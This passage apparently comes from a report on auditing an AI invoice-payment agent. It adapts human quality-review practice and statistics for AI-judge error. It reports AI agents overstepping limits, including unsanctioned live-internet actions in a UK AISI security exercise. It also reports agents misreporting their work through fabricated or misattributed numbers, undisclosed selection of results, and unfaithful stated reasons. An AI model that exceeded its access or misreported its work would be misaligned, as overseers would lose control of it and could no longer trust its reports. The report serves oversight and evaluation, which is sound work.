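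Managers may be able to judge the change without agreeing on an exact price such as $900, because they only need to decide whether a wrong refusal costs more than one and a third times as much as a wrong payment. Above that ratio the change does harm overall, since it prevents 20 wrong payments but causes 15 wrong refusals. Managers should also decide whether to count a wrong payment in full, since Mashaw points out that money paid to the wrong person is transferred, not destroyed.

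With separate counts, the company would also detect the change sooner. It would need about 14,000 reviews of each version of the instructions, or more than a year's work on each, to distinguish an overall error rate of 5% from one of 4.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. It would need only about 900 reviews of each version to detect the rise in wrong refusals from 20 to 35 per 1,000.

A company can also weight errors within each type by the amount of money involved. SSA's accuracy rate counts a clear mistake and a narrow one equally, and a company that did this would treat a wrong payment of $40 like one of $40,000. It can report the share of money paid wrongly alongside the share of decisions made wrongly, though a few very large invoices will make the money figure vary widely from month to month.

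### An error scheme for agents

Most of SSA's error categories have a close equivalent for the payment agent, but two of the agent's error types have no real counterpart in a claim file.

| Type of error | Example | Nearest SSA category |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | The agent has all the documents and pays an invoice that the contract excludes | Group I decisional |
| Wrong amount or date | It pays the right supplier $1,200 instead of $1,000 | Group II decisional |
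| Evidence not gathered | It pays without opening the contract | Group I or II documentation |
| Reasons that do not support the result | It refuses a duplicate invoice, which is right, but says the price is too high because it misread the currency | Technical correction for a wrong legal basis |
| Action outside the assignment | It pays correctly and also changes the supplier's stored bank details | None |
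| False report of work done | It pays correctly and records a contract check that it never made | None |

Missing evidence is often easier to obtain here than in a disability claim. An examiner may wait weeks for a hospital's records, but the contract is probably in the company's own database, so the reviewer can open it and decide whether the payment was right. Reviewers could then mark many of the 43 incomplete records correct or wrong within minutes. The exception is evidence that the company failed to keep. If the agent relied on a web page that has since changed and nobody saved a copy, no reviewer can reconstruct the original page.

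A correct decision made for bad reasons deserves more weight than SSA's nearest category suggests. Because copies of the agent share the same faults, the currency misreading will probably recur, and most invoices refused for that reason will not also be duplicates. The company should count such decisions as correct in its accuracy rate but investigate them as it would wrong decisions.

The company also needs to adapt SSA's practice of counting only the primary error. That practice works when several errors could explain the same bad decision. But an agent can act outside its assignment or make a false report and still reach a good decision, so the company needs a separate rate for each of these errors, or its figures will omit them.

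### Actions outside the assignment

An examiner who tampered with a claimant's bank details would face a disciplinary or criminal investigation, with little involvement from quality reviewers. An agent's operator has to look for such actions, because an agent with enough access may take them during ordinary work.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a serious case from a security exercise. It had run the exercise 122 times with several models, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, with 19 such actions in total. AISI's security staff discovered them after noticing unusual data leaving its systems. A review that checked only whether the agent had retrieved the data could have passed all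 10 runs.

How bad the unsanctioned actions look depends on the unit. Ten of the 122 runs, or 8%, contained at least one. The 19 actions average 0.16 per run, but this doesn't mean 16% of runs had one, since some runs contained several. If each run took 200 steps (an invented figure), fewer than one step in a thousand was unsanctioned.

Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, or 21%. That leaves one of the other 79 runs, or 1.3%, so the overall rate of 8% is misleading for both Mythos 5 and the other models.

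These percentages can't be used to predict how often such a model would misbehave at the payment company, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. Scientific American also reports that some of the prompts were misconfigured. But according to the magazine, the agents in some runs exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

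The company should use the share of runs with at least one outside action as its main rate, broken down by agent version, because runs are the unit that reviewers can sample and operators can stop. It should also list each outside action and the harm it did, because the rate counts a run that changes one supplier's bank details the same as a run that changes 500.

### False reports of work done

SSA has one category that comes close to a false report. If the state agency's summary lists a document as obtained but it isn't in the file, reviewers treat it as missing evidence, email the agency and give it ten business days to supply the document. They reasonably assume that a person forgot to upload it. But when an AI agent's record lists a missing document, the agent may never have obtained it.

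*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined false reports in research papers written by AI agents. It used a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote 15 papers based on their own computer experiments and left all their working files behind. An AI judge had failed 114 of the 135 papers on research integrity. The most common faults were mismatches between the paper and the work, such as a claim of 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320. Papers failed the judge's checks for overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, about 1% of the time or less.

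The failure rate also depends on whether you count papers or checks. A paper failed if it failed any of roughly 18 integrity checks, so 84% of the papers failed but only 20% of the checks did.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand to find out where the unsupported numbers came from. Of these, 45 were settings rather than results, 158 matched the experiment that the paper described, and 53 did not. In 47 of the 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. For example, the paper might present the result of a single trial as an average, or credit the new method with the old method's score. The other six numbers had no source in the files, though they might have come from a calculation that the agent didn't save. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed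 in this way.

Searching the files for each number therefore catches few unsupported ones. A program that did only this accepted between 87% and 95% of them. The payment agent could make the same kind of mistake by justifying a payment with a contract price of $1,200 that appears in the database under a different supplier. A reviewer who searches for "$1,200" will find it, so the reviewer has to open the contract that governs this invoice. The company can help by making the agent record the document and line each figure came from.

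The labelled sample was small, both labellers belonged to the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark in the sciences. A payment agent handles shorter tasks with fewer numbers, so the proportions could be quite different. But it is still necessary to check where a number came from, whatever the proportions are.

### What stated reasons are good for

The reviewer uses the examiner's written rationale to identify the findings behind the decision, then checks those findings against the evidence and the policy. In SSA's terms, a decision is supportable if it follows policy, does not contradict itself, and rests on evidence that makes the necessary facts more likely than not. The rationale does not have to be an honest account of the examiner's thinking to pass this test. An examiner might deny a claim out of irritation and then write a rationale that the file fully supports,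 and the denial would pass.

An agent's explanation can serve this purpose equally well. If the reason given is that the invoice exceeds the contract price, the reviewer can check both documents. How the agent actually reached the decision does not affect whether the refusal was justified.

How the agent reached a decision matters when the company wants to know what caused an error or whether the agent uses a factor that it shouldn't. The explanation then has to describe the agent's process accurately, as well as the invoice, and research gives little reason to assume that it does. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, one by Turpin and colleagues and one by Lanham and colleagues, which found that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer, even when the model has no incentive to deceive. Those studies tested much older models, but Alfaqeeh and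 colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Eulig on research agents that may defend a claimed mechanism even when their own data contradict it, and a 2025 benchmark by Ren and colleagues that measures honesty separately from accuracy. An agent that usually decides correctly could therefore still give unreliable accounts of how it decides.

The most useful of these cases for a reviewer is InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen for the research organisation Epoch AI. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe it, agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their working transcripts showed that they were aware of the selection, which a reviewer with only the final report would have missed. Reviewers should therefore compare the payment agent's explanation with its logged actions, although something can also influence a decision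 without appearing in the transcript.

The company can also test the agent's explanations by experiment, which an agency could not easily do with an examiner who remembers the file. Suppose reviewers take 100 refusals for which the agent gave an excessive price as the reason, change each invoice to match the contract, and run the agent again in a test system that can't move money. If it now pays 70 and still refuses 30, the price was not the deciding factor in those 30. Before concluding this, reviewers would have to rule out a second valid reason for refusal and rerun the original invoices to see how often the agent changes its answer by chance.

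Even the other 70 explanations may be incomplete. The agent might enforce the price limit for small suppliers but overlook it when large ones exceed it by the same amount, and its explanation of each refusal would still be accurate about the price. To detect this, reviewers could change the supplier's size and keep the price the same. If the agent then pays, the refusal depended on something the explanation left out, and reviewers should record the reasons as faulty even though they were true.

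## Keeping human reviewers consistent

Two careful reviewers can apply the same error categories to the same file and disagree about whether the decision was wrong, just as adjudicators disagree about claims. Ho and colleagues mention two SSA judges in one hearing office with the same population of claimants. One granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. If the payment company's reviewers differ even a fraction as much, its 5% error rate depends partly on which reviewer checked which file.

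### How far to defer

Suppose a contract lets a supplier recover "reasonable" travel costs, and the agent pays a $400 hotel bill. The reviewer would have approved at most $300. Whether the payment counts as an error depends on what question the company told its reviewers to answer.

If reviewers decide each case afresh (*de novo* review), the payment is an error. If they defer to any reasonable decision, the payment is correct as long as a sensible person could call $400 reasonable. If they predict what an appeal body would do, the payment is correct if the people who settle the company's disputes would let it stand.

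Ho and colleagues think that no single standard suits every agency. Fresh review is the strictest, but it takes longer and can replace the adjudicator's judgment with the reviewer's on questions where reasonable people differ. Prediction relies on the authority of a court that adjudicators already have to obey, and it can prevent some appeals. But courts in different regions may not be equally strict, and reviewers who consider only the result on appeal may pass a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. To use prediction, the payment company would also need somebody whose rulings its reviewers could predict, which is a problem if refused suppliers cannot appeal.

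SSA chose to have reviewers defer to well-supported decisions. Its 2022 manual told medical reviewers not to perform a "de novo" review (SSA 2022). The current rule, in SSA's *Substitution of Judgment (SOJ) in the Quality Review Process* (2025), forbids reviewers from substituting their judgment, which means disagreeing with a decision that follows policy, rests on enough evidence and is consistent with that evidence.

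In one of the manual's examples, a state medical consultant finds that a claimant can lift 20 pounds occasionally and 10 pounds frequently, which leads to an award. SSA's medical reviewer reads the same complete file and sets the limits at 50 and 25 pounds, which would lead to a denial. The reviewer explains the disagreement but can't name any evidence the consultant overlooked or policy the consultant misapplied, so the award stands. In the other example, the claimant was a cashier who also stocked shelves once a month. The state examiner matches this job to an occupational title that is too demanding for the claimant now, while the reviewer prefers a simpler cashier title that would lead to a denial. The reviewer has found no mistake in the examiner's analysis, so this award stands too.

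Under SSA's test, a reviewer who has considered everything and would still decide differently must accept the examiner's decision if three conditions are met. The examiner has documented the file as policy requires, the written rationale is clear and leaves no important inconsistency unexplained, and the evidence and policy support both the examiner's conclusion and the reviewer's.

The rule does not protect an examiner who misread a medical test, relied on another person's records or misdescribed the evidence. It also does not apply to documentation errors, so an examiner cannot defend a missing record as a matter of judgment.

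An AI agent has no professional judgment to respect, but the payment company would still benefit from separating mistakes from differences of opinion. Deferring to an agent is riskier than deferring to a person, because the agent's copies probably all decide close cases the same way. If the agent refuses every hotel bill above $300, reviewers will accept each refusal as defensible, even though no supplier ever gets the benefit of the doubt.

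Reviewers should note every case they would have decided differently, and what they would have decided, without counting it as an error. If they note 40 such cases in a month and 34 are claims that the agent refused and they would have paid, either the agent leans towards refusal or the reviewers lean towards payment. Managers can then write a clearer rule about hotel bills.

### Calibrating the reviewers

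Calibration means checking and adjusting reviewers so that they all apply the same standard and keep applying it over time. Ho and colleagues suggest that agencies review the reviewers, or have them review each other's work, partly because adjudicators get frustrated when their score seems to depend on who scored them.

The payment company could start by having every reviewer grade the same 30 files alone. Thirty random files would contain only one or two errors, so managers should choose a set with plenty of suspected errors and close calls. The reviewers then compare their answers, discuss the differences and add each decision to their written guide, with the file as an example.

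The next step is to have two reviewers independently check some ordinary cases. Software randomly selects 200 of the month's cases and sends each to a second reviewer, who doesn't know that anyone else has read it. If the total stays at 1,000 reviews, the company covers 800 different decisions instead of 1,000, which widens the margin of error on a 5% error rate from 1.35 to about 1.5 percentage points.

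When two reviewers disagree, a third settles the case without knowing who gave which answer, and records why they differed. One of them may have missed a document, which suggests that reviewers need more time. They may have read an unclear rule differently, so the guide needs another sentence. Or the case may be a real judgment call, and more training won't make people agree.

The third reviewer has to see cases that only the second reviewer flagged, as well as those that only the first flagged. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a reviewer who spots a possible error puts it on the agenda of a twice-weekly meeting. It counts as an error only if most of the reviewers and their chief agree, according to GAO. Because the reviewers discuss only suspected errors, they can rule some out but won't find the ones that the first reviewer missed.

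Finally, managers should check whether reviewers become stricter or more lenient over time. They could choose 100 difficult files and have reviewers grade them in January and again in July, mixed in with current work. If reviewers mark 50 of the files wrong in January and only 35 in July, they have probably become more lenient, which would explain part of any drop in the agent's error rate over those months. Managers must choose the files before the January grading. If they picked files that reviewers had already marked wrong, some would be marked correct in July simply because reviewers are inconsistent.

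### What agreement is worth

VA acknowledged more than twenty years ago that equally competent adjudicators could reach different decisions on the same evidence, but GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) found that VA did not systematically measure how much they varied. In 2023 the Board still did not assess its judges' consistency, and it disagreed with GAO's recommendation to study the issue. Basic measurement of consistency is not hard, and it works for reviewers as well as judges.

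Suppose two of the payment company's reviewers grade the same 1,000 decisions. Each flags 50 as wrong, and they agree on 25 of those.

| | Second reviewer flags an error | Second reviewer finds no error |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags an error | 25 | 25 |
| First reviewer finds no error | 25 | 925 |

They give the same answer on 950 of the 1,000 decisions, or 95%. But most of the decisions are correct, so two people who each flagged 50 files without reading any would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

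κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each reviewer flagged the same number of files but picked them at random. Both would flag a file with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so pₑ is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these reviewers achieve slightly less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

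Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If each reviewer had flagged 500 of the 1,000 files and they had disagreed on 50, they would still have agreed on 95%, but kappa would be 0.90. The company therefore shouldn't compare a kappa from a training batch with many errors with one from a random sample. It should always report the four counts alongside kappa.

Both reviewers report an error rate of 5%, which hides their disagreement from a manager who sees only the totals. The four counts are compatible with very different true rates. If only the 25 shared flags are real errors, each reviewer also raised 25 false alarms, and the agent's error rate is 2.5%. If every flag is a real error but each reviewer independently notices only half of the errors, the sample contains about 100 errors. Each reviewer catches 50, including 25 that both catch, and both miss another 25. The error rate is then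 10%. It could be higher still if some errors are hard for everyone to spot, because the reviewers would tend to miss the same ones.

The margin of 1.35 points covers only sampling error. With ten times as many reviews it would shrink to about 0.4 points, but the true rate could still be anywhere from 2.5% to 10%. A third reviewer can narrow that range when there is a fact to find, such as the price in a contract. For the $400 hotel bill, there is nothing more to look up. The company can rule that $400 is too much, but its error rate then partly measures how well the agent follows that ruling. The same human verdicts will also be used to check any AI reviewer, so their uncertainty will affect that check too.

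Changes in staffing can distort comparisons between months. Suppose one reviewer flags 7% of decisions and another flags 3%. If they share the work equally, the company reports 5%. If the more lenient reviewer does three-quarters of the work the next month, the company reports 4%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Comparisons between two versions of the agent are safer if the same reviewers grade both in random order, because a lenient reviewer is then lenient with both.

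### The review programme that didn't reduce remands

Reviewers can also agree with one another and all be too lenient. GAO wrote in 2002 that the Board of Veterans' Appeals began scoring the accuracy of its decisions in fiscal 1998. A veteran who loses there can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which often remands the case (sends it back to the Board). The review programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce remands.

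Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, tested whether the Board's quality review affected appeals and remands. The Board had randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft. Because selection was random, the unreviewed drafts served as a control group. Using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, the researchers found that review had no appreciable effect on either outcome. Their estimates were precise, so a shortage of data does not explain the result.

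The same four researchers reported in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) that reviewed cases "fared no better" than the rest. Ames had run the Board's quality review office, which gave him inside knowledge and perhaps a grievance. But because cases were selected at random, the main result doesn't depend on his opinion of the programme.

Part of the explanation is that reviewers rarely found errors. For more than a decade the Board reported accuracy rates of 91% to 95%, which means its reviewers found fault with fewer than one draft in ten. Even if every memorandum had saved a case from remand, most reviewed cases would have gone out unchanged. Two of the researchers, Ho and Marcus, give further figures in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article republished by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research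 (SIEPR). The Board's reviewers identified defective rationales at one-sixth the rate that the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court reversed or remanded three-quarters of them.

Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so the three-quarters figure doesn't mean that most of the decisions the reviewers passed were faulty. The one-sixth figure is stronger evidence because it compares two verdicts on the same decisions. The court may have been too strict and the reviewers right. Ridgway and Ames (2018) argue that appellate courts apply the rule requiring automatic remand too broadly. But the reviewers failed to anticipate how the court would actually rule, which they had to do if the programme was to reduce remands.

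The Board could become more lenient without rewriting its standard, and Ho and colleagues' 2021 report cites work by Ames and colleagues as evidence that an agency's standard can weaken this way. Reviewers may say they are predicting the appeal court but grade much more generously, especially when others want a high accuracy rate. The Board presented its accuracy rate to Congress and the public, and every error its reviewers recorded lowered that rate. The 2019 study concludes from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, since scoring well on "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, VA's general counsel had questioned the Board's figures in 2010 because the court was sending back so many cases.

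The Board has since been more open about its leniency. Officials told GAO that reviewers look only for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for judges' discretion. In fiscal 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they reviewed from the newer appeals process, for an accuracy rate of 91.9%. From fiscal 2019 to 2022, the court remanded, at least in part, more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations, a category that Board officials consider subjective.

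The Board told GAO that judges must now say in writing whether they accept a reviewer's feedback, and that they rejected only 0.35% of it between October 2023 and April 2024. The feedback is limited to undebatable errors, which judges should rarely reject, so the low rate doesn't show that reviewers catch most errors.

The payment company could repeat the Board's experiment with little extra work, because it also picks cases at random. If suppliers dispute decisions that reviewers passed as often as decisions that nobody reviewed, the reviewers are probably missing problems that suppliers notice. The company should also not judge its review team by the agent's accuracy rate, because that would give the reviewers the same reason to be lenient.

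### When the reviewer is grading an agent

An agent's log can run to hundreds of steps, most of them routine. The Board's judges had a similar problem. A typical case had thousands of pages, and they had 25 to 30 cases to decide each week. One judge told the researchers he was signing decisions he would never have signed in earlier years. Reviewers short of time will read different parts of a long log, so some of their disagreements will come from what they read rather than from the standard. The company should specify what everyone must read, such as the contract, the documents behind the stated reasons, and every action that moved money or changed a record.

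The agent's fluent explanations make errors harder to see. A careless examiner often writes a careless rationale, so the reviewer knows to look more closely. An agent usually writes equally well whether it is right or wrong. The Board's reviewers passed most of the rationales that the court found defective, and those were written for human judges. The payment company's reviewers will therefore probably need to check the agent's reasons against the documents rather than judge how they read.

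Reviewers may also defer to the agent out of habit. Under SSA's rule, a reviewer defers only after considering the evidence, but someone who sees the agent's answer first may stop looking too early. In the study by He and colleagues, code reviewers approved more changes without comment. They may have trusted the AI too much or had too much to read, and the data can't show which.

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents working alone with agents working alongside a person on 397 tasks, such as rebooking flights and writing code. Working with a person as an equal partner raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. More human involvement did not always help. In a further test of one of the models on coding and research tasks, the person volunteered information at a fixed point. This led to success on 27 tasks that had failed under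 equal partnership, but to failure on 13 that had succeeded.

However, an AI model played the person in these experiments, so they can't show whether real reviewers get tired or trust the agent too much. More than half of the tasks were also built around information or constraints the agent didn't start with, so some of the gain came from what the simulated person knew. A reviewer at the payment company may likewise be most useful when they can find out something the agent couldn't, for example by phoning the supplier.

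HAS-Bench is a better guide to preparing cases for calibration. A panel of AI reviewers independently judged whether each task was realistic and solvable, and the researchers revised or removed tasks on which the panel often disagreed. People then checked a sample. The company could prepare training files this way, but it should keep disputed cases in its monthly sample. In the example with two reviewers, dropping the 50 disputed decisions would leave 25 errors in 950. The reviewers would appear to agree perfectly, and the reported error rate would fall from 5% to 2.6%.

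The company can measure deference directly with an experiment. In a random half of the 1,000 monthly reviews, reviewers see the agent's decision and reasons from the start. In the other half, they see only the request and the evidence, decide for themselves, and then look at what the agent did. They can still apply SSA's rule and accept a reasonable decision that differs from their own. If the first group finds errors in 3% of cases and the second in 6%, the 3-point difference exceeds its margin of error of about 2.6 points. A third reviewer should check the extra errors, because people who decide without the agent's explanation may also overlook something the agent had noted.

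The company can also test reviewers by planting errors. Each month, managers add 20 test copies of decisions known to be wrong, modelled on the agent's real mistakes, and exclude them from the error rate. If reviewers catch 15 of the 20, they seem to find three-quarters of such errors, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 51% to 91%. After a year and 240 planted errors, the company would know the share to within about 5.5 percentage points. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and managers can copy only the kinds of error that somebody has already found.

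## Using AI reviewers and correcting for their mistakes

An AI reviewer is an AI model that grades the agent's decisions, and it could read all one million of them every month. Researchers often call such a model an LLM (large language model) judge. It makes mistakes too, and at this volume even a low error rate could produce tens of thousands of false alarms. The company can correct for these mistakes only if people keep deciding some of the same cases themselves.

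### Software that checks judges' drafts

SSA has used software to check disability decisions since 2017. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, called Insight, which looks for roughly 30 quality issues in a written decision. Insight extracts the judge's findings and reasons from the text, adds data from SSA's case system, and applies both fixed rules and machine-learning models. For example, if a draft cites a regulation for claimants of a certain age, Insight checks that age against the claimant's date of birth. The extraction works well partly because SSA's templates always put the findings in the same order. The payment company could make extraction easier for its AI reviewer by having the agent record its findings in a fixed format.

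Decision writers at hearing offices run Insight on drafts before the judge issues them, and analysts at the Appeals Council run it on decisions they are reviewing. In both places, a person reads the flags, decides whether there is an error and chooses what to do about it. *INSIGHT*, a federal catalogue entry updated in March 2025, still describes the program as decision support.

The evidence for Insight is encouraging but limited. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases at the Appeals Council. Analysts who used Insight recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. Adjudicators sent back 12.6% of the Insight users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of the other analysts' cases. But analysts chose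 whether to use Insight, and the better analysts may have been more likely to use it.

A second internal study looked at two of the flags and found that they were correct more than 86% of the time. This measure, called precision, leaves out errors that Insight doesn't flag. One user told the auditors about legal errors it had missed. Of the 274 users in the auditors' survey, 71 commented that the flags were inaccurate or needed improvement. SSA's policy office had never reviewed the flags. SSA introduced Insight at hearing offices to reduce the number of cases sent back to judges, but did not track whether it did.

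By 2019, SSA required decision writers to use Insight for fully favourable decisions but not for denials, which it planned to add. Like the model-driven review of awards, these first compulsory checks protected the agency from paying claims in error rather than protecting claimants from wrongful denials.

A person can read every Insight flag because someone is already working on each decision. The payment company's agent makes decisions without a person working on them, and an AI reviewer would flag far more than 1,000 cases a month.

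### What a flag rate means

If a wrong decision counts as the positive finding, as a disease does in a medical test, sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that the AI reviewer flags. Specificity is the share of correct decisions that it passes. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97, a month of the agent's work would look like this:

| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions | Total |
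|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer flags | 35,000 | 28,500 | 63,500 |
| AI reviewer passes | 15,000 | 921,500 | 936,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The AI reviewer flags 6.35% of decisions, although only 5% are wrong. Its precision is 55%, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1 and it flags 3% of the correct ones. The human reviewers would need more than five years to read one month's flagged decisions, and they would still not see the 15,000 errors that the AI reviewer passed.

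The company can work backwards from the flag rate to the error rate. Let p be the true error rate, q the flag rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flags consist of the errors it catches plus the correct decisions it wrongly flags:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

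p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here that is (0.0635 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0335 / 0.67, or 5%.

The formula is exact if the two accuracy figures are exact, but its result is very sensitive to specificity. With the same number of flags, a specificity of 0.96 would give an error rate of 3.6%, and 0.98 would give 6.4%. At 0.93 the formula returns a negative number, because an AI reviewer with that specificity would have raised more flags even if the agent made no errors.

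The company also can't measure specificity very precisely. If it spends its 1,000 human reviews on a random sample, they will include about 950 correct decisions and 50 wrong ones. That is enough to estimate specificity to within about 1.1 percentage points, but it only places sensitivity between 0.57 and 0.83. Carrying both uncertainties through the formula gives a margin of about 1.8 points on the agent's error rate. Without the AI reviewer, the same 1,000 human reviews gave a margin of 1.35 points, so adding a million AI verdicts made the estimate less precise.

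### When the AI reviewer's accuracy varies

The correction also assumes that the AI reviewer is as accurate on this month's cases as on those the company tested it on. Suppose it catches only 40% of this month's errors, perhaps because the agent has started to make subtler ones. The flag rate of 6.35% then corresponds to an error rate of 0.0335 / 0.37, or about 9%, but the company would still report 5%.

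Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out how large this mistake is. An AI reviewer reads the record of a run, and its accuracy can depend on how long the run is, what the task was or how it went wrong. Two agents that produce different kinds of run will therefore get different accuracy from the same reviewer. If Se₀ and Sp₀ are the figures from testing and Se and Sp are the real ones for this agent, the corrected error rate will be off by

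[p × (Se − Se₀) + (1 − p) × (Sp₀ − Sp)] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)

(An AI model, Claude, drafted the paper's proofs and the researchers checked them, but this formula takes only a few lines of algebra to confirm.)

The first term multiplies the change in sensitivity by p, which is small, and the second multiplies the change in specificity by 1 − p, which is close to 1. A small loss of specificity can therefore shift the reported error rate as much as a large loss of sensitivity. If specificity fell from 0.97 to 0.94 and nothing else changed, the company would report an error rate of 9.25% for an agent that still gets 5% of its decisions wrong.

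This could lead the company to choose the wrong agent. For example, a new version might make fewer errors, 4% instead of 5%, but open more documents and so produce longer records, on which the AI reviewer's specificity is only 0.94. The correction would put the new version's error rate at 8.3%, and the company would probably reject it.

There is some evidence that AI reviewers do worse on long records. Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of runs by web-browsing agents with verdicts from both experts and AI judges. Among the shortest third of runs, three AI judges recognised 84%, 88% and 88% of the successful ones. Among the longest third, which included runs cut off at a limit, they recognised 18%, 36% and 48%. In the payment company's terms, this is a sharp drop in specificity, since the judges marked successful runs as failures. Ameur and colleagues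 did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that length may not be the cause, because long runs may come from harder tasks.

Their own test used four agents and partly simulated data. They gave the fixed-rate correction the AI judge's exact average accuracy on the test runs, which favored it. Even so, the corrected success rate for one agent was off by 24.5 percentage points on average. The correction's 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 2% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When people also checked a random sample of each agent's own runs, the largest bias fell below 0.3 percentage points and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

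The result shows how badly a fixed correction can fail, but because the data were semi-synthetic, it gives little evidence of how often that happens. Ameur and colleagues say they still need real agents and live AI judges to measure the frequency.

An alternative is to measure the AI reviewer's accuracy separately for each kind of run. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted runs into 48 kinds by length, task and use of tools. With 600 human verdicts, only 21% of the agent's runs belonged to kinds with enough verdicts to measure accuracy, and the estimated success rate was off by an average of 19 points. With 4,800 verdicts, it was still off by about 8 points. A random human check of 12% of the agent's own runs reduced the error to about 2 points. The paper does not report how many runs that was, so the two methods may have needed quite different amounts of work.

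### Combining AI scores with human reviews

The payment company can use the same correction. Its software draws 1,000 of the month's decisions at random, and people judge them without seeing the AI reviewer's verdicts. The software scores each human and AI verdict as 1 if it found an error and 0 if it found the decision correct, then subtracts the AI score from the human one. The result is +1 if the AI reviewer missed an error, −1 if it raised a false alarm and 0 if the two agree. The average difference across the sample is the AI reviewer's net mistake, which the company adds to the AI reviewer's flag rate for all one million decisions.

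On average, the sample will contain 15 missed errors and 28.5 false alarms. Because false alarms outnumber missed errors, the measured error rate of 6.35% is 1.35 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate is 5%.

This works even if nobody knows how accurate the AI reviewer is. In the month when it catches only 40% of errors and the true rate is 9%, the sample will contain about 54 missed errors and 27 false alarms. The correction then adds 2.7 points, raising the estimate from 6.35% to about 9%. The method doesn't rely on old accuracy figures, because people draw a fresh random sample from the decisions they want to measure.

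However, the gain in precision is disappointing. The margin of error shrinks only from 1.35 points to 1.29, because the method treats every flag as an error when barely half of them are.

The simple correction can overcorrect for an unlucky sample. By chance, the 1,000 cases might include 70 that the AI reviewer flagged instead of the expected 63 or 64, and people might find 39 errors among those and 15 among the rest. Human reviews alone would put the error rate at 5.4%, which is probably too high because the sample has too many flagged cases. But the simple correction subtracts the full 0.65-point excess in flagged cases, giving 4.75%, which is too low.

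It is better to subtract only part of the excess:

estimate = human error rate in the sample + w × (flag rate in all decisions − flag rate in the sample)

Setting w to 0 ignores the AI reviewer, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. The best w is the share of flagged cases that are wrong minus the share of passed cases that are wrong. In the unlucky sample, the best w is 39/70 − 15/930, or 0.54. The estimate is then 5.4% − 0.54 × 0.65 points, or 5.05%. Over many samples, the best w reduces the margin of error to 1.08 points.

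The company can do better still by changing which cases people review. Ameur and colleagues recommend selecting each case with a probability proportional to how uncertain its outcome is, with a minimum probability for every case. A flagged decision is wrong about half the time, while a passed one is wrong only 1.6% of the time. This rule makes a flagged decision about four times as likely to be selected, so people would review about 212 flagged cases and 788 passed ones. The company then has to weight the two groups by their real shares of all decisions, as with any stratified sample.

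| How the company uses its 1,000 human reviews | Margin on a 5% error rate |
|---|---|
| To measure sensitivity and specificity for the Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.8 points |
| Alone, without an AI reviewer | ±1.35 points |
| With the simple correction | ±1.29 points |
| With the best weight | ±1.08 points |
| With the best weight and extra reviews of flagged cases | ±0.92 points |

The last method also finds about 130 errors a month instead of 50, because people spend more time where the errors are. The precision it adds depends on the case mix. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, checking every case with the same probability produced only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation, but in the payment example the difference is more than a third.

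These margins are all calculated as if the human verdict were correct, so a narrower margin can make a wrong figure look more reliable. The AI reviewer can help a little. It should disagree with the human reviewer on about 44 cases in a random sample of 1,000, and a third reviewer could settle these the same way as disagreements between two human reviewers.

### How many human reviews are still needed

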